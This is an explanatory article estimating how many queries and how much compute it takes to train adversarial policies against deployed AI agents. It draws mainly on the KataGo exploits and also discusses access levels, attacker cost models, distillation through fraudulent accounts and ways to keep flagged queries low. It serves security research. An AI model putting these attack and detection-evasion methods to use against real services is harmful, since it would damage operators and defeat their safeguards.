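# How many queries it takes to train an exploiter against a deployed AI agent

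## Exploiters, queries and levels of access

An exploiter is a policy trained to beat one particular AI agent, the target. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Much of the literature calls the target the "victim" and the exploiter an "adversarial policy".

Exploiters can need far less training than the agents they beat. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps on simple contact sports. Their exploiters trained for 20 million steps. In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The exploiter playing the blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker, by lying in positions that disrupted the runner's policy.

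To train an exploiter, an attacker has to find out how the target responds. Each request for a response is a query. Depending on the study, a query may be one evaluation of a neural network, one move, one whole game or one call to a language model. A count means little without its unit, since a single game can contain hundreds of moves.

### Beating one opponent and losing to the rest

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, so nobody can exploit them. People rarely manage this. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 62 people played 480 games each, and just over half threw rock most often.

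Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. Against someone who favors scissors, the same policy loses on average.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 43 programs, most of them old tournament entries, that play matches of 1,000 rounds. One program throws only rock, so a policy of constant paper beats it in all 1,000 rounds. Against the whole collection, constant paper loses by an average of 613.5 points a match. Game theorists call constant paper a best response to the rock program because no policy does better against it. The program's exploitability is the number of points by which a best response beats it, here 1,000.

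The pattern holds well beyond toy games. A best response earns the most against the opponent it was built for, but other strategies may exploit it, as *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains in a discussion of poker. The original opponent may also exploit it if the attacker has modeled that opponent wrongly. An attacker with one target can accept being exploitable by other strategies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained exploiters that beat the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to human amateurs.

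Self-play, the training method behind many of the strongest game-playing agents, can leave such holes. The agent plays copies of itself and keeps whatever wins. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of an agent for the video game StarCraft II, describes how this can go in circles, as if an agent that plays rock were replaced by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version losing the ability to beat an earlier one. To fix this, DeepMind added "exploiter agents" to the training pool to expose the main agent's flaws rather than to beat every opponent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes the most focused kind, which trains only against the latest version of the main agent. An attacker does much the same thing from outside, without the developer's free and unlimited access to both players.

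### Why a fixed target makes the problem ordinary

Learning to beat an opponent is harder when the opponent is also learning, because what worked earlier may stop working. This difficulty goes away if the target's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues set out this argument formally.

At each step the game is in some situation *s*. The attacker picks an action *a*, the target picks an action *b*, and the rules *T* determine what happens next. The target draws *b* from the probabilities π(*s*) that its policy assigns in that situation. Since π never changes, the attacker can fold it into the rules:

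T′(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, *a*, *b*), with *b* drawn from π(*s*)

We can fold in the attacker's reward in the same way. This leaves a game with one player, one set of rules and a score to maximize. Such a game is a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), and off-the-shelf software exists for it. Playing against the opponent who favors rock is then like choosing among three levers on a slot machine. Paper scores 0.25 a round on average, rock scores 0 and scissors loses 0.25.

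But the attacker does not know T′, because even someone who knows the rules of the game does not know π. The attacker can learn what an action leads to only by trying it and observing the target's response, so each training step requires one response from the target. Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, which amounts to 20 million queries if each action by the target counts as one. For each exploiter they reported, they picked the best of five training runs, which brings the total to 100 million queries, not counting an earlier search over training settings. Published counts usually cover only the run that worked, so an estimate of the total queries an attacker needs should also include the other runs.

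How many queries a target takes depends heavily on what the attacker already knows about it. Take the rock-favoring player again. An attacker who suspects a simple preference can just throw paper, and after about 44 rounds the average gain will typically stand two standard errors above zero, enough to rule out luck in most cases. General-purpose learning is far hungrier. Lanctot and colleagues trained standard reinforcement-learning algorithms against each of their 43 programs until the results stopped improving, which took millions of matches, or billions of single throws. These exploiters won by 420.3 points a match on average. The best opponent already in the collection managed 316.1, so much of the damage was available without any training. (Training to convergence also asks for more than an attacker needs, who may be happy just to win.)

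The reduction to a single-player problem works only if the situation *s* includes everything the target reacts to. Some rock-paper-scissors programs base their moves on earlier rounds, and ten rounds between two players can unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. Including this history in *s* keeps the problem single-player but gives the attacker many more situations to learn about.

The choice of unit can also make query counts misleading. Before each move, the Go exploiter of Wang and colleagues searches hundreds of possible continuations and runs the target's network to predict the target's replies in them. Each turn is therefore one query if the unit is a move, but it can be hundreds if the unit is a network evaluation.

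### Levels of access

What an attacker can see of the target ranges from everything to nothing.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What answers the training queries |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Read the target's weights, compute gradients through it, run it on anything | The attacker's own hardware |
| Gray-box | Run the target's network on any input, with the weights hidden | Usually the attacker's own hardware |
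| Black-box | Interact with the target in the ordinary way and watch what it does | Usually the live service |
| Recordings only | Study the target's past behavior, without choosing the situations | Nothing: the responses already exist |
| No contact | Train against something else and try the result on the target | The attacker's own hardware, running another agent |

Weights are the numbers that training has set inside a neural network, and a gradient gives the direction in which to change an input to change the output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the interfaces available to any user. According to Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning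 with Adversarial Policy*, such an attacker has no access to the settings and rewards used in training, the target's own estimates of how well it is doing, its architecture, its weights or its internal activity.

Recordings of a target's past play can be very useful to an attacker. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) analyzes rock-paper-scissors matches on Facebook, where an app showed players their opponent's past throws before each match. Someone who responded optimally to the predictable part of an opponent's play would have won almost 42% of throws and lost about 27%, for a profit of 14.3 cents on each dollar bet. Experienced players made about 1.5 cents, partly because their opponents were reacting to the players' own histories, which the app did not show them. Recordings in general often leave out some of what the target was reacting to, and an attacker who has only recordings cannot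 query the target to find out.

To use recordings against a more complex agent, attackers usually train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and then attack the surrogate. An attacker with no contact depends on transfer, meaning an attack developed on one system has to work on another. Wang and colleagues call this "an extreme case of a black-box attack".

The meaning of "gray-box" varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who can evaluate the target's network on arbitrary inputs, including positions that no game has reached. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) uses it for an attacker who can train against a fixed opponent but cannot inspect its weights. Gleave and colleagues had called that arrangement black-box three years earlier, and Adam Gleave is an author of all three papers. In *Can We Infer Confidential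 Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), a grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the language model and holds data similar to the training set. NIST uses the term for a whole range of cases, which is accurate but does not help with counting queries. Wang and colleagues' sense is the most useful for estimating queries, because the freedom to choose any input directly changes the number.

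### What the labels leave out

Two attacks with the same label can need very different numbers of queries. Most of the difference comes from five assumptions, which papers often state only briefly or leave the reader to infer.

The number of queries also depends on whether the attacker can reset the position. An attacker with a copy of a Go program can set up any board and get the program's reply with one query. Someone playing the live program has to reach that board through play. Reaching a position 100 moves into the game takes 50 of the target's moves, and if the target plays with some randomness, the position may never come up again. A count measured with resets can therefore be far too low for an attacker who has to play every game from the start.

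*Does the target return probabilities or only actions?* If the rock-favoring player announced the odds (a half, a quarter, a quarter), one query would replace those 44 rounds. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, mostly on image classifiers, distinguishes services that return only a label, those that add confidence scores for the top few labels and those that return every score. More detail should reduce the number of queries an attack needs, though attackers do not always know how to use it. In one of the survey's tests, an attack that saw only labels mostly outperformed two that also saw the top confidence score. Hiding the scores is therefore a weaker defense than it looks, at least until someone measures how many queries the best label-only attack needs.

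Gleave and colleagues assume that the target stays fixed, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. But many deployed agents change, either because the operator updates them or because they learn from play. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses matches between people and a rock-paper-scissors program that counts how often a player repeats a move or switches to another. Each use of a strategy makes it easier for the program to predict, so the strategy's chance of winning the next round stays the same or falls. A larger query budget (the maximum number of queries the attacker may make) can therefore hurt the attacker. In one comparison, the initial screening of strategies took 2 rounds under a small budget and 32 under a larger one, which gave the program more time to learn the strategy before the attacker could confirm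 that it worked. Strictly speaking, such a program is still a fixed rule with a long memory, and an attacker who could restart it at will could train against it in the usual way, but attackers often can't restart a live service.

*Is the reward visible?* Gleave and colleagues gave their exploiters a signal only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so each piece of feedback took a whole game's worth of queries. Some other methods get richer feedback by assuming that the attacker can see the rewards the target received in training. Zheng and colleagues rightly point out that an outsider would struggle to obtain these rewards, and their own method uses a signal of whether the target succeeded. Even that signal may be missing, but an attacker can sometimes succeed without it. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) studies repeated games in which a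 player sees the opponent's moves but never the score, and shows how to win nearly every round against several kinds of biased opponent. Those opponents are deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same circumstances. A target that randomizes would be harder to predict.

*Does a simulator exist?* A simulator is a program that runs the game or task without the target. An attacker who has one can use it to learn the basics, such as how to make legal moves or keep a robot upright, and save queries for learning about the target. Without one, the attacker has to do all of this early practice on the live service, at the service's speed. Lacking a simulator also limits the attacker's other options. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training a surrogate from scratch requires the original training environment,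 and that imitating the target instead requires either recordings of what it observed and did or the ability to query it. Much work described as black-box assumes, without emphasizing it, that the attacker has one of these.

### Live queries, local queries and the attacker's bill

Live queries go to the deployed service, and its operator can count, limit, charge for or refuse them. Local queries run on the attacker's own hardware, against a copy of the target, a similar agent or a surrogate, and the operator never sees them.

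An attacker's level of access does not determine whether the queries are live or local. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that sits on the attacker's own machine inside a sealed enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights. Access is strictly black-box, but the attacker can query as often as the hardware allows. Conversely, a hosted analysis service that accepts any board position gives gray-box access, but every query to it is live. Attackers can also move between levels. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks with the same short title, a model on customers' devices gives white-box access to any malicious customer, and someone who steals a black-box model can work in a white-box setting from then on. In the case of theft, a limited number of live queries gives the attacker an unlimited number of local ones.

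The attacker's total cost is therefore:

cost = (live queries × price per live query) + own computation + accounts + expected cost of being caught

The only expense for local queries is computation, meaning hardware and electricity. The operator sets the price of live queries, and the more of them an attack needs, the lower the price at which it stops being worthwhile. Attackers may pay well below the list price. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. They were copying the abilities of language models, known as distillation, rather than training exploiters, but anyone who needs a great many live queries faces the same expenses.

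Accounts are one of those expenses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three laboratories made over 16 million exchanges with the AI company's model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a campaign of this kind has to budget for a steady supply of new accounts as well as for queries.

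The risk of being caught is the hardest factor to estimate, partly because some queries attract more attention than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for attacks on systems that filter out malware or harmful content. A query that the system flags as bad can lead to throttling or a suspended account, while for an innocuous one the attacker pays only the query fee. Their attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed many more queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea with algorithms that minimize total cost when some queries cost more than others. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) questions whether such reductions are enough, since even a few hundred flagged queries can alert a defender.

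Detection can raise an attacker's costs even if it doesn't lead to a ban. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. An attacker who kept up the same traffic and spending would then pay 10 to 100 times as much for each useful response.

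## When the attacker can run a copy of the agent

An attacker who runs a copy of the target pays only for computation. The best measurements of that cost come from attacks on KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

Wang and colleagues trained two exploiters against KataGo. The first exploits the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession. KataGo passes when its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The exploiter then passes too and wins, because under the scoring rules KataGo trained on, a few stray enemy stones keep it from counting most of its territory. The second exploiter lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often doesn't detect the danger until one move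 before the capture. Training the second exploiter took about 100 times as much computation as training the first.

### How the exploiter trains

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to choose the next line to follow. Go programmers call each pass a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. With one visit per move, KataGo relies on the network alone and plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman beyond 128 visits per move.

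The exploiter has the same design but a much smaller network, which starts with random weights. It trains in a loop:

1. The exploiter plays a game against a frozen copy of KataGo. On its turns, the copy searches and moves as it would against anyone.
2. On the exploiter's turns, it runs a search of 600 visits. Where the exploiter would be the one to move, the search uses the exploiter's network. Where KataGo would be the one to move, the search runs KataGo's network and draws a reply from the probabilities it returns.
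3. The training software keeps only the positions in which the exploiter moved. It adjusts the exploiter's network to favor the moves that the search preferred and to predict the result of the game.
4. Once the exploiter wins often enough (half its games in the early stages, three quarters later), the software swaps in a stronger copy.

The second step depends on gray-box access. A Go program normally plans as if its opponent used the same network it does, an assumption that would be badly wrong here.

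Replies drawn from KataGo's network are imperfect predictions, because KataGo searches before it moves and the exploiter uses only the raw network. Wang and colleagues also tried a recursive variant that runs KataGo's full search for each predicted reply, which multiplies the number of network evaluations by the number of visits per search. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits a move, 300 predicted replies take about 1.2 million network evaluations instead of 300.

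The recursive variant's extra accuracy sometimes helps. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the passing exploiter won 15% of its games with the low-compute variant and 88% with the recursive one. But the fully trained cyclic exploiter did so well with the low-compute variant that the recursive one was no better up to 128 target visits, and beyond that it took too much compute to test. An attacker can also simulate only part of the target's search. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the exploiter had lost a winning advantage against KataGo at a million visits. Simulating 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two of them, and 100 visits in three, though the last took 100,000. The low-compute variant is the one to use when estimating what an attack requires, since it was enough to beat KataGo at superhuman settings.

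### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues measure computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on one Nvidia V100, a data-center chip. The last column below shows their total GPU-days divided by the number of games.

| | Games | GPU-days | GPU time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploiter | 91,800 | 20.4 | 19 seconds |
| Cyclic exploiter | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 190 seconds |
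| KataGo itself | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | at least 24 seconds |

The passing exploiter won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, but it stopped winning once KataGo used 32 visits. The cyclic exploiter won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. At ten million visits, one move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the cyclic exploiter took 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game took about eight times as much computation on average. An attacker who runs the target locally also has to supply the computation for the target's moves. The early games needed little because they used small versions of KataGo that did no search. Later, the training software kept doubling or otherwise raising the target's search budget, up to 131,072 visits a move, and the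 computation per game rose roughly in proportion. The number of games therefore greatly understates the computation this attack required.

The 14% is probably a little high, because Wang and colleagues treat their figure for KataGo's training compute as a lower bound. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the heavier search in KataGo's later training and estimates the total at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the exploiter's share to 10%.

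An attacker with modest aims could also have stopped training early. After 750 GPU-days, the cyclic exploiter won 65% of its games against a version of KataGo that was patched to resist the passing trick and played at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that setting, though they prepared the exploiter for targets that search far more.

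### From games to network evaluations

An operator selling access to a Go program would measure usage in moves or network evaluations rather than GPU-days. Converting the published figures to these units requires several assumptions, so the results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The number of moves comes from the training log. The cyclic exploiter trained for 545 million steps, with one position per step, and the software used each position about four times. That implies about 136 million different positions, each from one of the exploiter's turns. The exploiter played 1.01 million games, so it had about 135 turns per game, and KataGo would have had about as many.

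Game records give a similar number. The research's companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows 24 of the cyclic exploiter's games, which average 388 moves, or 194 per player. These games used the full board, but only 35% of the training games did, and the average training board had about 74% of the full board's area. If game length is proportional to board area, the training games averaged about 140 turns per player.

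The next step is to count how often the exploiter's search runs KataGo's network. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of the 600 visits do, since half of the positions in the search are ones where KataGo would move:

1.01 million games × 135 turns × 300 evaluations ≈ 41 billion evaluations

This leaves out the evaluations KataGo used to choose its own moves. Wang and colleagues do not break down their games by search budget, but the passing exploiter's training gives a rate for estimating the total, because its target did no search. If the passing exploiter's games also had 135 turns per player, its training took about 3.7 billion evaluations of KataGo's network in 20.4 GPU-days, or roughly 180 million per GPU-day. At that rate, the cyclic exploiter's 2,223 GPU-days would cover about 400 billion evaluations, nine tenths of them for KataGo's own search.

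| Unit | Passing exploiter | Cyclic exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 91,800 | 1.01 million |
| Moves by the target | 12 million | 136 million |
| Target evaluations in the exploiter's search | 3.7 billion | 41 billion |
| All target evaluations | 3.7 billion | about 400 billion |

The 400 billion is the least certain number in the table. The passing exploiter's games may have been shorter, and the small early versions of KataGo ran faster than the later ones. KataGo also reuses stored results when a search returns to the same position, which its developer, David Wu, says typically saves 20 to 50% of the computation in a search. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Even so, the same attack takes a million queries when counted in one unit and hundreds of billions when counted in another.

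KataGo's code and networks are free to download, and Wang and colleagues ran all of these queries on their own copies of KataGo, using rented or institutional GPUs. KataGo is still available this way. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, automatically downloads a recent version with a fixed network and runs it on a single Nvidia GPU.

The exploiter also needs the copy after training, because it keeps running KataGo's network to plan its moves. In a full-board game this comes to about 58,000 local evaluations. The operator of a hosted KataGo under attack would see only about 190 requests for a move, the same as in any long game. (The copy helps but is not essential at this stage. Tseng and colleagues tested three later exploiters without any search, and they still won 13 to 29% of games against targets using 512 visits.)

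At one move per second, an attacker training against a live KataGo rather than a copy would need more than four years of continuous play to collect 136 million moves, though parallel games would shorten that. If the service returned only moves, the attacker could not make the other 41 billion queries.

### Help from older and weaker versions

The attackers had earlier versions of KataGo as well as the final one, because its developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout its training. They trained the cyclic exploiter against progressively stronger opponents, in 28 stages. It started against a tiny early network and worked through ten older checkpoints before it reached the final one, which it then played at 1 visit, 2 visits, 4 visits and so on.

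The ladder solves a problem for any attacker starting from scratch. A random network loses nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method helps somewhat, because the network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, and it can learn those from lost games. The passing exploiter could start higher up the ladder, against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

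Later experiments suggest that control over the target's search matters more than access to its old checkpoints, at least for an attacker who already has a working exploiter. In one run, Tseng and colleagues trained against an intermediate version of a target, then switched to the finished version with a search budget of 64 visits. The exploiter won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. Starting the finished version at 4 visits worked much better, so they concluded they could probably have skipped the intermediate version and saved 420 GPU-days. In another run, even going from 4 visits to 8 was too abrupt, so they raised the budget one visit at a time.

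Few live services let a user reduce the opponent's strength this finely. Both of the original exploiters started by training against older checkpoints, so their counts don't measure how many queries it would take to train a randomly initialized network against only the final KataGo. That would probably take more. An estimate for a target with no publicly available earlier versions should treat the published figures as likely too low.

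### What a new attack costs after a defense

The simplest defense was a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves outside its own secure territory. The passing exploiter lost every game against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then ran their method again and found the cyclic attack. Training compute rose about a hundredfold, from 20.4 to 2,223 GPU-days, mostly because the new exploiter was trained to beat a target that searches. Tseng and colleagues report that the cyclic run could first beat KataGo without search after 164 GPU-days, so the patch raised the compute needed to beat that weaker target by a factor of about eight.

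The cyclic weakness is harder to remove with a rule. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the exploiter against defended networks, and after another 1,155 GPU-days it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

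Tseng and colleagues then trained exploiters against later KataGo networks and a target they had hardened themselves. In the table below, "new GPU-days" excludes the training of any earlier exploiter that the attackers started from, but the share of the target's training computation includes it. The number of moves by the target is an estimate, again based on four training steps per position.

| Target | Exploiter | New GPU-days | Share of target's computation | Moves by target | Wins (target's visits per move) |
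|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 136 million | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | up to 42 million | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 163 million | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 158 million | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 293 | 9% | 53 million | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
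| Hardened over nine rounds | From the ninth round | 5,114 over all rounds | 26% | 897 million | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Hardened over nine rounds | Atari | 1,237 | 5% | 141 million | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Hardened over nine rounds | Stalling | 211 | 9% | 24 million | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |

The gift exploiter found a new kind of mistake, whereas all the other exploiters in the table capture some form of ring. KataGo needlessly lets the gift exploiter capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then prevents KataGo from taking back what it needs.

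Whether KataGo's defenses increased the computation needed to train an exploiter depends on where the attacker starts. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which carried it out, states that the new attacks took more training computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. That is true of the exploiters that win at high search, if the training they inherited is counted. The large-ring exploiter took 3,671 GPU-days in total, about 1.7 times as much as the original. But KataGo's own training had nearly doubled over the same period, so the ratio of the exploiter's training computation to KataGo's hardly changed. Someone who already had the 2023 exploiter needed only the last 293 GPU-days.

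That figure also shows how hard it is to predict the compute an attack will take. Wang and colleagues made a rough guess, from the progress of their 2023 run, that a win rate above 90% at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, roughly eight times what the undefended network had required. The large-ring exploiter reached 75% with a small fraction of that compute, against a network with 4.7 times as much training on cyclic positions. The comparison is loose because the win rates differ and the two targets had different network designs. A defender who measured only Tseng and colleagues' slower exploiter of December 2023 would have overestimated the compute needed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this run suffered from too long a series of training stages and from finding a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

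The nine-round experiment is the most serious attempt to make attacks require more computation. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary strength. Each round of defense took 8 to 85 GPU-days, compared with 238 to 1,195 for each round of attack. Over the whole experiment, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defenses.

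That ratio favors the defender less than it seems to, because a defender has to find an attack before training against it. Preparing the final target took 282 GPU-days of defense training and another 4,109 to train the exploiters for the first eight rounds, on top of the original exploiter. The ninth-round exploiter still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. It had trained against each hardened version in turn, which an outsider normally could not do.

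The atari and stalling exploiters are a better guide to how much compute an outsider would need, because they trained only against the finished target. In Go, a stone or group is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move, and the atari exploiter leaves many of its own stones in that state. The defense helped little at low search. The atari exploiter won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter did against undefended KataGo, and the stalling exploiter needed just 211 GPU-days beyond the original's training.

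At high search, by contrast, the atari exploiter won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits after using 1,401 GPU-days in total, while the original exploiter was winning 94% at that setting after 1,206. This is the clearest sign in either paper that a defense can increase the compute an attacker needs, although it doesn't show by how much, since neither outside attack reached a high win rate. A stalled run also doesn't prove that the target is safe. The original exploiter made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

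A local attacker has to run the target's search during training, but can train against a version that searches less than the deployed one. Making the deployed agent search more therefore may not increase the compute needed to train an exploiter. The large-ring exploiter never trained against more than 1,024 visits, yet it won 56% of its games at 65,536. The gift, atari and stalling exploiters did not carry over in this way, and Tseng and colleagues could not identify what made the difference. More search does help the defender on average, but the operator has to spend the extra compute in every game, while the attacker may never have to match it.

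Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on a KataGo network released after May 2024. That month KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues left out because their attack software needed more engineering work to run them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a different network design against the original cyclic exploiter. This measures resistance to an old attack, and KataGo's defended networks had passed similar tests before newly trained attacks beat them. The number of queries needed to train a new exploiter against the current KataGo is therefore unknown, but an attacker can still make all of them locally.

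## When the attacker can run only a similar agent

If an operator keeps an agent's weights private, attackers can't run a copy of it, but they may still be able to run a similar agent and hope that an attack on it transfers to the target. All their training queries are then local, and the first request they send to the live service can be the first move of the attack. The number of live queries depends on how many attempts they need to succeed, and doesn't include the million games of practice.

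### The Go exploiter against other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both are open source and learned by self-play, as KataGo did, but they have different networks. The exploiter won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

Those rates are low, but the opponents were very strong. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had consistently beaten top professionals at 80,000 visits. The exploiter loses to human amateurs, so it can't have won these games by playing well.

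Some of the drop from 97% probably comes from the exploiter's search, which predicts the opponent's replies by running KataGo's network. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often reply differently, so the exploiter plans around wrong predictions. An attacker could fix this by swapping in the opponent's own network, but only if the program is open.

### When a 6% win rate pays

Let *p* be the chance of winning, *W* the value of a win, *L* the cost of a loss and *f* the price of playing one game. The attacker's expected profit per game is:

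profit = *p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *f*

With 8 wins in 132 games against Leela Zero, the attack pays if *W* is greater than 15.5*L* + 16.5*f*. If playing is free, a win must be worth more than about 15 times what a loss costs. Against ELF OpenGo, the multiple is about 27. These thresholds are rough. For Leela Zero, 8 wins in 132 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 3% to 12%, which would put the multiple between roughly 8 and 30.

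An attacker who wins 6% of games would quickly lose money playing for equal stakes. But that rate is enough if a single win earns a large prize or causes a serious failure, and losing has almost no consequences. The attacker has about a 95% chance of winning at least once in 48 games. If those games run as long as the exploiter's games against KataGo, they take about 9,000 live moves, compared with the 136 million local moves used in training.

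The formula also shows that prices work well against unreliable attacks. Every extra dollar per game raises the prize the attacker needs by $16.50.

### A person who learned the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the exploiter's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available there, which had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine also beat it after giving it the enormous advantage of nine free moves at the start.

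The player uses a small group of their own stones as bait, and the program forms the ring by surrounding them. The player has to capture the ring and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Fifteen live games are very few compared with the million local games that produced the exploiter. Wang and colleagues illustrate four of Pelrine's games, which lasted between 199 and 237 moves, so 15 games come to around 1,600 moves by the bot. No plausible cap on queries would stop someone from playing 15 games of normal length. Charging for each game wouldn't stop them either, because an attacker who wins 14 games in 15 needs only about $1.07 more in prize money per win to cover each extra dollar charged per game.

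The count of 15 games excludes the expert's time and any practice beforehand. JBXKata005 is also a custom version of KataGo, so it is closely related to the program the exploiter had trained against. Pelrine's win against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits is better evidence that the attack transfers between programs. Other players have since used it against several more programs, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy. FineArt and Golaxy are both closed source, so these wins show that the weakness exists in closed programs, but not how often a player can exploit it.

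A person probably does better than the exploiter here because the person has learned an idea and can adapt it to an opponent who replies unexpectedly. Not every exploit is so easy to learn, however. Pelrine later tried to copy the newer attacks that Tseng and colleagues found:

| Attack copied | Target's visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Won |
| Gift | 256 and 512 | Lost every attempt |
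| Retrained cyclic | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

The gift attack works only if the target searches one corner of the board deeply enough to offer two stones, but not deeply enough to find what follows. An exploiter can do this at 512 visits, but a person apparently can't. In the large-ring case, Pelrine played against KataGo's December 2023 network, although the exploiter had trained against the May 2024 one.

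### What makes transfer fail

An exploit can fit one version of an agent so closely that it works much less often against another. For much of its training, the passing exploiter won over 90% of its games against both the finished KataGo network and the earlier one it had started against. As it kept training against the finished network, its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues also compared exploiters trained separately against the two networks, and each did better against its own target, even though the finished network is the stronger player.

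The cyclic exploiter also became weaker against its original target after it was retrained against the May 2023 network, with its win rate falling from 97% to 56%. The last exploiter may be the most specialized, so an attacker who wants an exploiter to transfer should save earlier versions during training and try those too.

Some exploits depend on a single setting in the target program. The stalling exploiter passes on its first few moves. When the exploiter plays Black, the target could pass in reply and win at once, because White starts with a few compensation points. A KataGo setting prevents that pass, and the attack as Black fails when the setting is off. Another exploiter trained against the version of KataGo patched to resist the passing trick. It learned to exploit the patch by creating positions where the right move was to pass, but it lost to KataGo without the patch. An attacker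 who practices on an open program usually can't see how a closed one is configured.

Updates to the deployed agent can also make an exploit stop working. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two exploiters, the gift exploiter and the retrained cyclic exploiter, to KataGo's training. Against the network of May 2024, the retrained cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits was 3%, down from 65% against its original target. The gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games. Such training only works against exploits the developer has already seen, and the large-ring exploiter later beat the updated network.

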